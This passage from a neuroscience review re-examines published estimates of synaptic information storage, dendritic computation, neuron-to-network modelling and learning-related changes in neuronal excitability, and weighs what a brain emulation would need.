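The entropy of the bins includes variation caused by noise, so a synapse whose size varied completely at random could have high entropy while storing nothing. A synapse's storage capacity depends on how much can be inferred about its target size from its actual size.

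Even under the 2015 calculation's assumptions, 26 sizes would carry less than 4.7 bits. An observer who mistakes 31% of spines for a neighbouring size loses about 1.2 bits per synapse, which leaves about 3.5 bits. In the 2024 analysis, the bins are narrower relative to the noise, so errors would be more common.

A simple model gives a better estimate. Suppose that the natural logarithm of spine volume follows a bell curve. The coefficient of variation across all 288 spines was 1.045, which corresponds to a standard deviation of √ln(1 + 1.045²) ≈ 0.86 on the logarithmic scale. If the noise also follows a bell curve on this scale, the recoverable information is

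I = log₂(total spread / noise)

With noise of 0.12, this is log₂(0.86/0.12), or about 2.8 bits.

However, 0.12 is probably too low. It is the median of standard deviations each calculated from only two spines, and such a median is typically about 0.67 times the true standard deviation. Dividing 0.12 by 0.67 gives noise of about 0.18, and log₂(0.86/0.18) is about 2.3 bits, or roughly five distinguishable sizes. With this much noise, a spine whose target size was the middle of one of the 24 bins would end up in a different bin more than 60% of the time.

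Bartol and colleagues' comparison group supports the lower figure. They measured 127 pairs of spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites, and these were no more alike than spines chosen at random. Their median variation was 0.39, compared with 0.083 for pairs that shared both axon and dendrite. The ratio is 4.7, which corresponds to log₂4.7 ≈ 2.2 bits. Both medians come from pairs of spines, so this estimate needs no correction for two-spine samples.

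The estimate is uncertain because there are few pairs. Moving the measured noise up or down by one standard error gives a range of 1.8 to 3.0 bits. The bell curve is also only an approximation. The average and median volumes in the block imply a somewhat wider spread of sizes, which would add about 0.3 bits.

The true noise could be lower than the variation measured within pairs, because two synapses on the same dendrite may have had slightly different histories, so Bartol and colleagues call their measurement an upper bound. Measurement error, typically about 1% of a spine's volume, explains little of the variation. But neighbouring spines might resemble each other partly because they exchange molecules or compete for them, which would make activity appear to set size more precisely than it does.

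### Other brain regions and other mammals

In *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018) applied the 2015 method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. They implanted electrodes in two rats and induced LTP on one side of the brain, leaving the other side as a control. They preserved the tissue 30 minutes later and found 6.5 distinguishable sizes (2.7 bits) on the control side and 12.9 (3.7 bits) on the LTP side.

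On the control side, however, spines that shared an axon and a dendrite were no more alike in size than spines paired at random, with a median variation of 0.46 for both. Shared history had no detectable effect on size, so the pairs provide no evidence that these synapses had stored anything, yet the method still gave an estimate of 2.7 bits. After LTP, the variation was 0.26 within true pairs and 0.47 within random pairs. That ratio corresponds to about 0.9 bits, but there were only 8 true pairs, and their variation did not differ significantly from that of the true pairs on the control side.

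Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, reanalysed these spines with the binning method and added two more rats, whose tissue they preserved two hours after inducing LTP. The entropy was 2.0 bits in the controls, 3.0 bits after 30 minutes and 2.7 bits after two hours. Samavat and colleagues suggest that pairs match poorly in the dentate gyrus because its cells are much less active than those in CA1, so the two synapses share less of the activity that would make them alike. This is plausible, but it makes the method harder to interpret, because a poor match could mean either that synapses are imprecise or that activity has done little to set their sizes.

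Pairs in the mouse cortex match poorly too. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, examined 124 pairs from another group's published reconstruction and found a correlation of only 0.23 between the sizes of the two synapses. If two synapses share a target size and deviate from it independently, a correlation of r corresponds to ½ log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits, or about 0.2 bits here.

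Dvorkin and Ziv also dispute how well the original rat pairs match. They calculate that the two spines in a pair differed about twofold in volume on average, whereas the median variation implies a difference of less than 20%. A few very badly matched pairs could explain the gap, because they would raise the average but barely affect the median. If twofold differences were typical, the recoverable information would fall to about half a bit.

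A much larger reconstruction suggests that activity may control synapse size in only two steps. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type in the visual cortex of a mouse (*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, 2022). Two overlapping bell curves fitted the logarithms of spine volume better than one, and the centre of the "large" curve corresponded to about 4.5 times the volume of the "small" one. They modelled each synapse's size as a two-state part, small or large, plus a continuous part.

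In 160 cases, one neuron contacted another through exactly two synapses. Both synapses were in the small state in about half of these cases and in the large state in a third. They were in different states in only 18% of cases, compared with the 49% expected if the states were independent. The remaining, continuous variation in size had no detectable correlation between the two synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that activity may switch synapses between the two states, while spontaneous fluctuations produce most of the continuous variation. If so, a synapse's activity history would determine at most 1 bit of its size, as in theoretical models with two-valued weights.

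The researchers are cautious about this interpretation. The evidence for two separate peaks was only just statistically significant, and the peaks disappeared when the analysis included synapses from axons whose cell of origin was unknown. A mixture of cell types may have blurred the pattern, or two states may just be a convenient description of the data.

In their 2024 paper on LTP, Samavat and colleagues in the Salk group objected to an earlier version of this work because the mouse pairs included synapses on different dendrites, often far apart, whereas the rat pairs were close neighbours. They also argued that sizes were correlated within each of the two peaks, so each synapse probably holds more than one bit. The published analysis found no such remaining correlation, and the two states matched at least as well in widely separated pairs as in closer ones. But even the closer group included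 synapses up to about 46 micrometres apart, so this result does not fully answer the objection about distance.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used a method that does not need pairs. They collected the average and spread of spine sizes from published studies of eight kinds of mammal, including mice, cats, dolphins and humans, and calculated the entropy of each distribution. Spine volumes and surface areas held 1.9 to 3.4 bits, equivalent to about 4 to 10 sizes. Volumes in the rat hippocampus held 2.7 to 2.8 bits.

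To convert a smooth distribution of spine sizes into bits, Karbowski and Urban had to choose the smallest meaningful difference in size. They based it on random fluctuations in the number of molecules of actin, the protein that gives a spine its shape. For spines with the average volume in the CA1 block, this difference is about 40% of the volume, more than twice the corrected noise from the pairs. Changing the assumed noise by half can change the entropy by as much as 40%. Their estimate also includes the entropy of the noise, so its closeness to the corrected estimate of 2.3 bits does not independently confirm either one.

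The following table compares the published estimates with the information implied by how closely paired synapses match.

| Synapses | Published estimate, bits | Bits implied by matching |
|---|---|---|
| Rat CA1 | 4.7, or 4.1 to 4.59 | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| Rat dentate gyrus, control | 2.7, or 2.0 | About 0 |
| Rat dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after LTP | 3.7, or 3.0 | About 0.9 |
| Mouse cortex, 124 pairs | None | About 0.2 |
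| Mouse visual cortex, 160 pairs | None | About 0.4 |

The last column estimates the extent to which a pair's shared history determined synapse size in each tissue. The method treats all size differences within a pair as noise, so a synapse might be able to store more than the estimate if signals specific to it also set its size.

### How well size predicts strength

All these estimates assume that a synapse's size is a good guide to its strength. The most direct support comes from experiments that measure both in the same synapses. In 2021, Simone Holler and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then located the connecting synapses with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's strength increased in proportion to its size. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite this work as showing that the total size of the synapses between two neurons approximately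 predicts the strength of the connection.

The relation looks weaker in living animals, at least with the methods now available. In *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, Rais and Wiegert (2026) used light to activate neurons on one side of the hippocampus in awake mice and measured calcium signals in spines on the other side. They repeated this every four days for 16 days. Among the 175 spines that responded at least once, the correlation between spine volume and calcium response size was 0.27, so volume accounted for about 7% of the variation in response.

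This probably underestimates how well size predicts strength. Calcium enters a spine mainly through NMDA receptors and other voltage-dependent channels, so the calcium signal is not proportional to synaptic strength. Some responses may also have been too weak to detect, and a light microscope measures a spine's volume much less precisely than an electron microscope does.

Most of the spines that responded did so in only one of the five sessions. A spine's volume did not differ significantly between sessions when it responded and sessions when it did not. Each dendrite's total response stayed stable despite the changes in which spines responded. Rais and Wiegert suggest that random changes in transmitter release and fluctuations in the calcium response itself could explain part of the variation at single spines.

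Strength also has several components. Samavat and colleagues list the release probability, the number of transmitter packets, the number of receptors, and how much the response grows or shrinks during a burst of spikes. Two synapses of equal size could have the same average strength and still respond differently to the second spike of a burst. To build an emulation from electron microscope images, researchers would need rules for estimating each component from synapse size, probably with separate rules for each type of cell.

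### Synapses change size spontaneously

An image shows a synapse's size at one moment, but synapses keep changing even when no spikes reach them. Dvorkin and Ziv tracked the sizes of synapses in networks of rat cortical neurons grown in dishes. They measured size by the brightness of a fluorescent tag on PSD-95, a protein in the dense layer that holds the receptors. Over two days, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size. When a drug blocked all spikes, the gap was still 23% to 24%.

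They then estimated how much of the change was due to activity:

- For two synapses that shared an axon and a dendrite, the correlation between their changes in size was 0.34.
- For synapses on the same neuron but with different axons, it was as low as 0.06. This reflects changes that affect the whole cell.
- For perfectly matched changes, which the experimenters imitated by varying the brightness of the laser, the measured correlation was 0.78. Measurement noise kept it below 1.

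The share due to specific activity is therefore (0.34 − 0.06)/0.78, or about 36%. The share due to independent changes at each synapse is (0.78 − 0.34)/0.78, or about 56%. Dvorkin and Ziv round these to 40% and 50% and attribute the remaining 10% to changes across the whole cell.

Dvorkin and Ziv found the same correlation between the sizes of paired synapses, 0.23, in the mouse cortex and in neurons grown in a dish. Neurons in a dish lack the chemical signals that accompany attention and reward, which may make activity more effective at changing synapses in a living brain. If those signals made activity control size much more tightly, paired synapses should have matched better in the cortex.

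Statman, Kaufman and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process*, showed that a simple random process reproduces these changes. If x is a synapse's size, then

xₜ₊₁ = εₜxₜ + ηₜ

where ε and η are random numbers, drawn afresh at each step. The first multiplies the present size and is slightly below 1 on average, while the second adds a small amount. Large synapses therefore tend to shrink and small ones to grow, so the overall distribution of sizes stays stable while individual synapses move around within it.

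Statman and colleagues estimated from 1,087 synapses in culture that ε averages 0.9923 per half hour. At that rate, a synapse that starts larger than average loses half of its excess size in about 45 hours and more than 90% in a week. If every synapse in a living brain behaved like this, synaptic sizes alone could not preserve a memory for years.

Some synapses in living animals seem to be more stable. In Rais and Wiegert's mice, about 20% of spines were present in every session over 16 days, and these were larger on average than the rest. Dvorkin and Ziv also suggest that random changes may cancel out when several synapses connect the same two neurons, or when a memory involves very many synapses. They cite an estimate that learning one new movement changed about 410,000 synapses in a mouse's motor cortex. Slow hidden variables like those in Benna and Fusi's model could also counteract the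 drift.

Because synapses change spontaneously, very precise measurement is less important for an emulation. If an animal keeps its memories while individual synapses vary by tens of per cent, independent measurement errors of a similar size may do little harm. An error that made every synapse of one type too strong would be more serious, because it would not average out.

### Totals for one neuron and for the whole brain

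These totals assume that a neuron has 10,000 synapses, that a human brain has 100 trillion, and that every synapse can vary independently.

| Estimate | Bits per synapse | One neuron | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 47,000 bits (5.9 kilobytes) | 59 terabytes |
| Samavat and colleagues, CA1 | 4.1 | 41,000 bits (5.1 kilobytes) | 51 terabytes |
| CA1 pairs, corrected for noise | 2.3 | 23,000 bits (2.9 kilobytes) | 29 terabytes |
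| Karbowski and Urban | 1.9 to 3.4 | 19,000 to 34,000 bits (2.4 to 4.3 kilobytes) | 24 to 43 terabytes |

The brain totals are only illustrative because they apply measurements from small samples to every synapse in a human brain. Synapses are also not fully independent. Two synapses that share an axon and a dendrite store much of the same information if their sizes match, and the precision of the CA1 estimate depends on that match.

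The totals for one neuron describe how much information its synaptic sizes could hold, which may be more than the neuron can use. The corrected figure of 23,000 bits happens to be close to the perceptron's limit of 20,000 bits, but the two numbers measure different things.

Publicity for the 2015 study said that the brain could store ten times as much as scientists had thought, and at least a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). The tenfold increase was in the number of distinguishable synapse sizes, which adds only log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits per synapse. The study's estimate of 4.7 bits is about two to five times the 1 or 2 bits assumed earlier. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses hold about 59 terabytes, and they would need 80 bits each to hold a petabyte.

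## Recordings and models of single neurons: computing power and short-lived state

The size of a synapse indicates roughly how strongly it acts on its own. But a neuron in a living brain receives many signals at once, and signals that reach the same dendrite can together trigger electrical events that none of them would cause alone. Recordings and detailed computer models show that a single neuron can therefore respond to its inputs in very complex ways, and an emulation has to reproduce those responses. This complexity does not by itself show that a neuron has extra memory, because none of the studies measured how much a neuron stores, and much of the additional state involved lasts less than a second.

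### Electrical events inside a dendrite

A dendrite conducts signals like a leaky cable, so a small voltage change near its tip shrinks on the way to the cell body. If dendrites did nothing else, a neuron would roughly add up its inputs and give less weight to distant ones. But dendrites also have membrane channels that open when the voltage rises, so enough input in one place can trigger a local electrical event.

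Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, describe sodium spikes and plateau potentials as two extremes. Sodium spikes are brief and need many inputs within a few milliseconds on a short stretch of dendrite. They are sensitive to small changes in the input and do not spread reliably. Plateau potentials, which depend on NMDA receptors, last longer and tolerate more variation in where and when the inputs arrive.

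The NMDA receptor's magnesium plug, which makes LTP depend on voltage, also lets neighbouring active synapses boost each other's currents. An active synapse raises the voltage of its branch, which helps expel the magnesium from receptors at other active synapses nearby. More current then flows in and raises the voltage further. If the same inputs were spread over many branches, each would raise the local voltage only slightly, and most of the NMDA receptors would stay plugged.

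A neuron's response also depends on the order of its inputs. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) models one dendritic branch of a mouse neuron with nine excitatory synapses. Activating them one after another from the tip towards the cell body has a larger effect than the reverse order, partly because signals from the tip take longer to arrive and so overlap with the later ones. Nine synapses can fire in 362,880 different orders. The branch's response varies with the order even though its synaptic weights stay fixed, whereas a neuron that only counted its inputs would respond to every order in the same way.

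In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported another kind of local event, which depends on calcium channels, in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, describes dendritic events of this kind as largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and smaller when the input is stronger.

A branch with such events can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), meaning it responds only when exactly one of two inputs is active. A perceptron cannot do this because, if each input alone reaches the threshold, the two together exceed it by even more. In the human dendrite, one input could trigger a large event and make the cell fire, while both together would produce only a small one. The recordings show what a human dendrite can do when experimenters inject current into it, but not how often it does so in a working brain.

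Jones's *New Window Into Brain's Computational Function* reports that Stephen Williams and colleagues found dendritic sodium spikes in both human and rat neurons from the same cortical layers, so not all dendritic events are unique to human neurons.

### Imitating a neuron with an artificial network

Beniaguev, Segev and London estimated the complexity of a whole neuron's responses from the size of the artificial network needed to imitate them. Their work appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. The neuron was itself a computer model, of a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory type) from layer 5 of the rat cortex. The model divides the cell into small compartments and calculates the voltage in each one, using 12 kinds of ion channel in the dendrites. The method had four steps:

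1. Send random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the model's dendrites, and record when the model fires.
2. Train an artificial network to predict, from the same input, whether the model fires in each millisecond.
3. Test the network on input that was not part of its training.
4. Repeat with networks of different sizes until one fits well.

Their main measure of fit was the AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

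| Neuron model | Network that fitted well | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron that adds up 100 inputs | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | 7 hidden layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

Removing NMDA receptors reduced the network from seven layers of hidden units (artificial neurons between its input and output) to one. Without these receptors, inputs to the uppermost dendrites also had almost no influence on the network's predictions, even though the neuron model could still produce calcium spikes there.

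Seven layers of 128 units make 896 artificial neurons. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a note from the Hebrew University brain research centre where the team works, gives about 600 to 900 and describes this as potential complexity. Researchers do not yet know how much of that complexity the brain uses.

Beniaguev and colleagues call the depth of seven layers an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training did not find. The result also depends on the details of the cell model and on its input, which was random.

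A model can fit a neuron's voltage well on average and still make important errors. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel simulated a neuron from the CA1 region of the hippocampus with 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs, arranged to resemble those it would receive as an animal ran round a track. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in the cell body's voltage below the firing threshold. But it missed many of the small, sharp voltage jumps that dendritic sodium spikes cause at the cell body, which strongly affect exactly when the cell fires.

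The simple model failed because its units had no internal state. The output of such a unit stays high as long as its input does, whereas a sodium spike ends quickly even if the input continues. Giving each unit a short-lived internal state more than doubled the share of sodium-related variation the model explained, but at least 30% remained unexplained.

Kim and colleagues also found that an AUC-type measure could not detect how sodium spikes changed the timing of the cell's output, because almost every millisecond contains no spike. If a neuron fires once per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% produces about two false spikes for every real one, though some of these may fall within a few milliseconds of a real spike. An emulation could therefore score very well on AUC and still fire at the wrong times.

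### Human neurons and rat neurons

Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and VU Amsterdam used the same approach to compare species. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from several layers of the cortex. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Instead of searching for the right network size for each neuron, the team trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how badly it did. Their functional complexity index (FCI) is

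FCI = ½ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC))

The score is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. It averaged 0.38 for the human neurons and 0.22 for the rat neurons, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network's ranking errors were therefore about twice as common for human neurons. The lowest human score (0.31) was higher than the highest rat score (0.25) in the team's published data, *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face.

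Two features of human neurons explained most of the difference:

- **Larger dendrites.** The total surface area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81%.
- **Stronger and steeper NMDA responses.** The team gave human neurons rat synapses and vice versa. Human synapses made neurons of either species more complex. Human receptor strength or human sensitivity to voltage had only a small effect without the other.

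In one simulation, the team activated more and more human synapses at once on a single branch. Up to about 35 synapses, each added synapse had a smaller effect at the cell body than the one before. Beyond that, the response rose steeply as the branch produced an NMDA spike.

Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reported that human cells can do more complex computations than those of "other mammals", but the study compared them only with rat cells. It also did not test whether more complex neurons make an animal more intelligent. The modeled dendrites had no voltage-dependent channels apart from the NMDA receptors at synapses, so they could not produce sodium spikes or the calcium events that Gidon and colleagues recorded. Aizenbud and colleagues explain that few models with such channels have been checked against experiments. They also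 cite conflicting evidence on whether human NMDA receptors are more sensitive to voltage.

In the published data, the required network depth depends heavily on the set-up. One of the rat neurons comes from the same 2011 source as the layer 5 cell in the earlier work. A three-layer network predicted the rat neuron's spikes with an AUC of 0.997, better than the seven-layer network had done, probably in part because the newer neuron model had simpler dendrites.

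### Dendrites that change before or after the cell body

Most of this evidence comes from models or tissue outside the body. But in July 2026, Attila Losonczy's group at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center published recordings from living mice in *Science*. In *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, Halilovic calls the recordings the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body.

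The group used voltage imaging, which makes changes in voltage visible under a microscope, to record from several parts of individual neurons in the hippocampus. Meanwhile, the mice ran through virtual environments in search of rewards. There were three main findings:

- In familiar environments, activity in the dendrites generally matched activity in the cell body.
- When the researchers moved the reward within a familiar environment, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept remnants of their earlier activity.
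- In a completely new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did. The cell body caught up only after repeated exploration.

Losonczy suggests that dendrites may serve as local "memory devices". Their voltage cannot store the memory, because even a plateau potential ends long before a mouse leaves a place and returns. Something slower must preserve the earlier pattern, and there are at least three possibilities.

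One possible explanation is that synapses on different branches changed at different speeds. After the reward moved, some branches may have kept their old synaptic weights while others changed. Each branch's activity would then depend on its own synapses, and the cell body's activity on their combined effect. This could also explain why some dendrites changed first in a new environment. LTP is confined to active synapses, so one branch could start responding to a new location early, and the cell body would begin to fire there only once enough input had strengthened.

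Another possibility is that earlier activity altered the ion channels in one branch and made it respond more strongly to the same input. The third is that the neurons sending signals to that branch kept firing in the old pattern, in which case the memory was somewhere else.

Changed synapses can explain both findings, so the recordings are not strong evidence that any other part of the dendrite stores memory. A more direct test would be to stimulate the same synapses in the same way before and after learning. If each synapse had kept its strength but the branch responded differently when several were stimulated at once, the change would probably be in the branch's channels. An emulation would need accurate weights and the position of each synapse if the synapses had changed, or measurements of channels in individual branches if the channels had.

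### Why a complex response is not a stored memory

A neuron can have a complex response without storing anything, just as a circuit that multiplies two large numbers keeps nothing from one calculation to the next. Each of the artificial networks receives only a fixed window of recent input and has no record of anything earlier. For the simple neuron in Beniaguev and colleagues' study, a window of 80 milliseconds was enough. That neuron's voltage decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so an input has less than 2% of its original effect after 80 milliseconds. In the layer 5 model, the current through NMDA receptors decays more slowly, with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, but it too is almost gone within half a second. A network without long-term memory can imitate these model neurons because they have none either. Their synaptic weights and channels stay the same throughout the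 simulation.

The size of the network is also a poor measure of how much information the neuron stores. According to the Hugging Face page, the file for each three-layer network in the human and rat study takes up 59 megabytes. Bartol and colleagues' estimate for the synapses of one neuron is about 5.9 kilobytes, one ten-thousandth as much. Most of the network's numbers describe the shape of the cell and the physics of its membrane, which the animal did not learn.

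Beniaguev and colleagues make a similar distinction. They model the neuron as a deep network in which learning changes only the first layer, which corresponds to the synapses. The deeper layers are fixed and represent how the cell combines its inputs. Branching can increase how much a neuron can learn, as the capacity models showed, but the information would still lie in the weights and positions of its synapses.

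None of these studies measured storage, which would require exposing a neuron to different experiences, waiting, and then testing how reliably each experience can be identified from the neuron's state or responses.

### The Purkinje cell's 2^51 states

Momentary states can easily be mistaken for stored bits, as a calculation for the cerebellum's Purkinje cells shows. In *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues (2024) built models from the shapes of 19 mouse cells and 6 human cells. They injected a current that rose and fell ten times per second into one dendrite at a time and calculated how strongly the current affected the others. From this they found the average number of dendrites that respond together, then divided the total number of spine-bearing dendrites by that average to get the number of independent compartments.

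| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Spine-bearing dendrites | About 250 | About 750 |
| Average number that respond together | 31.2 | 14.7 |
| Independent compartments | 8 | 51 |
| Possible on-off combinations | 2^8 = 256 | 2^51 ≈ 2.25 × 10^15 |
| Information in one combination | 8 bits | 51 bits |

If each compartment is either active or inactive, n compartments have 2^n combinations. Masoli and colleagues call this number the cell's maximum computational capacity.

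Specifying one of 2^51 equally likely combinations takes only 51 bits. Mistaking 2^51 for the number of bits would give one human Purkinje cell a capacity of about 281 terabytes, almost five times the 59 terabytes that Bartol and colleagues' figure implies for all the synapses in a human brain.

Those 51 bits describe which compartments are active at one moment. They are not a memory, because the next inputs produce a different combination. Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, note that the slow synaptic currents in these cells last up to hundreds of milliseconds. Unless something makes a combination persist, the cell loses it in about that time. The cell's synaptic weights can store far more information for far longer. Brunel estimates that one Purkinje cell can learn up to 40,000 associations, a figure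 almost 800 times larger than 51 bits.

The count of 51 compartments is also uncertain. The 2024 paper treats the number of combinations as an upper limit, because many combinations may produce the same output and real compartments are neither fully independent nor simply on or off. The human models were based on recordings from only three cells and took many properties from rodents. The 2025 review raises the estimate of spines on a human Purkinje cell from about 38,000 to 360,000, and leaves open whether more realistic assumptions about spines would change the count of states.

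There is better evidence that Purkinje cells have separate compartments at all. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, report that all human Purkinje cells have several main branches, and that mouse cells with this shape can receive separate signals in different branches. But the number of compartments that act independently can change from moment to moment. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a 2018 modelling study of cells in the cortex, reports that this number depends partly on how much background input a neuron receives.

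### What an emulation would have to add

An emulation that treated each neuron as a weighted sum and a threshold would miss most of these effects. It would need three additions.

| Addition | Example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Up to 1,880 in a model of one human Purkinje cell | The shape of that individual's dendrites, from a wiring map |
| Local channel properties | 12 kinds of channel in the dendrites of the layer 5 model | Recordings from cells of the same type |
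| Short-lived variables | Voltage in each compartment, and how many channels are open | Calculated by the model as it runs |

A detailed wiring map can supply the compartments, but including them makes the model much larger. Adding individual spines to the Purkinje models increased the number of compartments about a hundredfold.

Channel properties are harder to obtain, because an ordinary wiring map does not show them. Masoli and colleagues (2024) adjusted the channels in each Purkinje cell model until its behaviour matched recordings. Fitting the largest human cell took 19 hours on 288 processor cores. Nobody could repeat this for all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, and most of them could never be recorded, so an emulation would have to use typical values for each cell type.

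Those values would have to come from the right species. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sodium and potassium channels in human cortical neurons respond at voltages 5 to 12 mV higher than in mice. Human synapses in the upper layers of the cortex also recover within half a second after a rapid burst of spikes, while rodent synapses take longer. A human emulation with rodent values could respond wrongly to rapid input even if its wiring and weights were perfect.

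An emulation can start its short-lived variables at ordinary values unless it must reproduce an exact course of activity. It also might not need to simulate every channel. Beniaguev and colleagues' trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated. However, each network is trained to reproduce the responses of one cell, and training all the networks in the human and rat study took about 2.3 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. Emulation builders would need a network that could adapt to a new dendrite's shape and synapses without retraining.

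Typical channel values will not be enough, however, if learning changes the channels of particular cells or branches.

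## Experiments on excitability: memory in a neuron's ion channels

Learning changes ion channels as well as synapses. In mice, removing one type of channel from one type of neuron prevents most of this change and impairs a simple form of learning. Some neurons also keep a trace of past conditions for hours, probably in their channels, while their ordinary activity looks normal. But the changes measured so far mostly affect a whole cell, so they could store far less information than thousands of separate synapses. They may mainly determine which cells take part in a memory.

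### How channels set a neuron's response

Intrinsic excitability depends partly on how many channels are open when the neuron is at rest. By Ohm's law, an input current I changes the voltage by

V = I × R

where R is the membrane's resistance. Open channels let current leak out, so a neuron with fewer open channels has a higher resistance, and the same input brings it closer to firing.

The type of channel matters too. Sodium channels let positive charge in and drive the spike, so adding them tends to lower the threshold. Potassium channels let positive charge out and oppose firing. One potassium channel, SK2, opens when calcium enters the cell during a burst of spikes. The potassium outflow then lowers the voltage for a while and delays the next spike, so a cell with fewer SK2 channels fires more spikes in response to the same input. Simulations in *Learning intrinsic excitability in medium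 spiny neurons* (Scheler, 2014) showed that varying the channels within their natural range is enough to make neurons of one type respond clearly differently to the same current.

Spikes usually start in the axon initial segment, a short stretch of axon near the cell body that is packed with channels. According to *Axon Initial Segment*, a 2026 review, activity can change this segment's length, position and mix of channels, all of which affect how the neuron fires. Changes to the channels in one dendritic branch can alter how that branch responds without affecting the others.

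Neurons can chemically modify their existing ion channels, or insert more into the membrane, within seconds to minutes. Changes that require new proteins take hours to days.

### Learning without SK2 channels

Researchers first linked learning to excitability in sea slugs, and later in animals trained by eyeblink conditioning to close an eye at a light or tone that predicts a puff of air. *SK2 channels in cerebellar Purkinje cells contribute to excitability modulation* (Grasselli, Boele and colleagues, 2020) cites recordings from rabbits whose Purkinje cell dendrites were more excitable a day and even a month after training. Rabbits that received the stimuli unpaired showed no such increase.

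To test whether learning needs these changes, Grasselli and colleagues bred mice whose Purkinje cells lacked SK2 channels. In brain slices from normal mice, eight seconds of current pulses made Purkinje cells fire 55% more spikes in response to a later test current. Cells without SK2 fired about as many spikes as before (94%), but their synapses could still change. One procedure weakened the synapses to 73% of their starting strength, compared with 64% in normal mice, and another strengthened them to 143%, compared with 131%. Neither difference was significant.

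The team then trained 11 mice without SK2 and 26 normal mice to blink at a flash of light. Over ten sessions, the mice without SK2 closed their eyes less often and less fully, although their timing was nearly normal. They had no general problem with learning, since they learned faster than normal mice in another task, which reversed the reflex that keeps the gaze steady as the head turns.

Removing SK2 also changed how the cells behaved before any training. They fired more in response to injected current, but in one part of the cerebellum their spontaneous firing rate fell from 82 to 56 spikes per second. The learned blink depends on a pause in Purkinje cell firing, which may be harder to produce in a more excitable cell. The mice might therefore have learned poorly because their cells started with the wrong excitability, rather than because the cells couldn't adjust it.

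Grasselli and colleagues answer this objection with a second strain of mice, whose Purkinje cells lack the enzyme calcineurin. Those cells can't raise their excitability either, but they start out less excitable than normal, and the mice have similar trouble learning to blink. This suggests that the ability to adjust excitability matters more than its starting level. The comparison isn't decisive, because the second strain also lacks LTP. Hansel and Yuste (2024), in *Neural ensembles*, describe related evidence from awake mice. Purkinje cells' responses stopped changing with experience if SK2 was missing, but still changed, though less, if LTP was impaired.

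The mice lacked SK2 before, during and after training, so the experiment can't distinguish effects on forming a memory from effects on keeping or expressing it. *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*, a 2026 systematic review, concludes that no single mechanism explains this kind of learning, and lists excitability among several that may contribute.

### Excitability in groups of cortical neurons

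An ensemble is a group of neurons that tend to be active at the same time. Researchers had created ensembles in the visual cortex of living mice by repeatedly activating chosen neurons with light. According to Hebb's theory, these ensembles would form because the synapses between the neurons grew stronger. In *Intrinsic excitability mechanisms of neuronal ensemble formation* (2022), Alejandre-García, Kim and colleagues imitated the procedure in brain slices, where they could record from single cells. They activated neurons with light or electrical current ten times a second for 4 seconds, paused for 10 seconds, and repeated this cycle for up to 30 minutes.

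Afterwards, the average correlation between the spontaneous activity of paired neurons rose from 0.02 to 0.2, although only 2 of the 13 pairs had a direct connection. Both excitability and synapses had changed:

| Average measurement | Before | Just after | After 20 to 30 minutes' rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per test current | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Membrane resistance, megaohms | 278 | 305 | – |
| Firing threshold, mV | −41 | −43.7 | – |
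| Current through one connection, picoamps | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| Voltage response to one connection, mV | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.8 |

The resting voltage stayed at about −73 mV. If the membrane acted as a simple resistor, the changes in resistance and threshold would together reduce the steady current needed to make a neuron fire from 115 to 96 picoamps, or by about a sixth. Stimulating one cell at a time also raised its excitability, so the effect did not require a network. It took 15 to 20 minutes to appear, stayed stable during 80 minutes of stimulation, and was still present 30 minutes after stimulation stopped.

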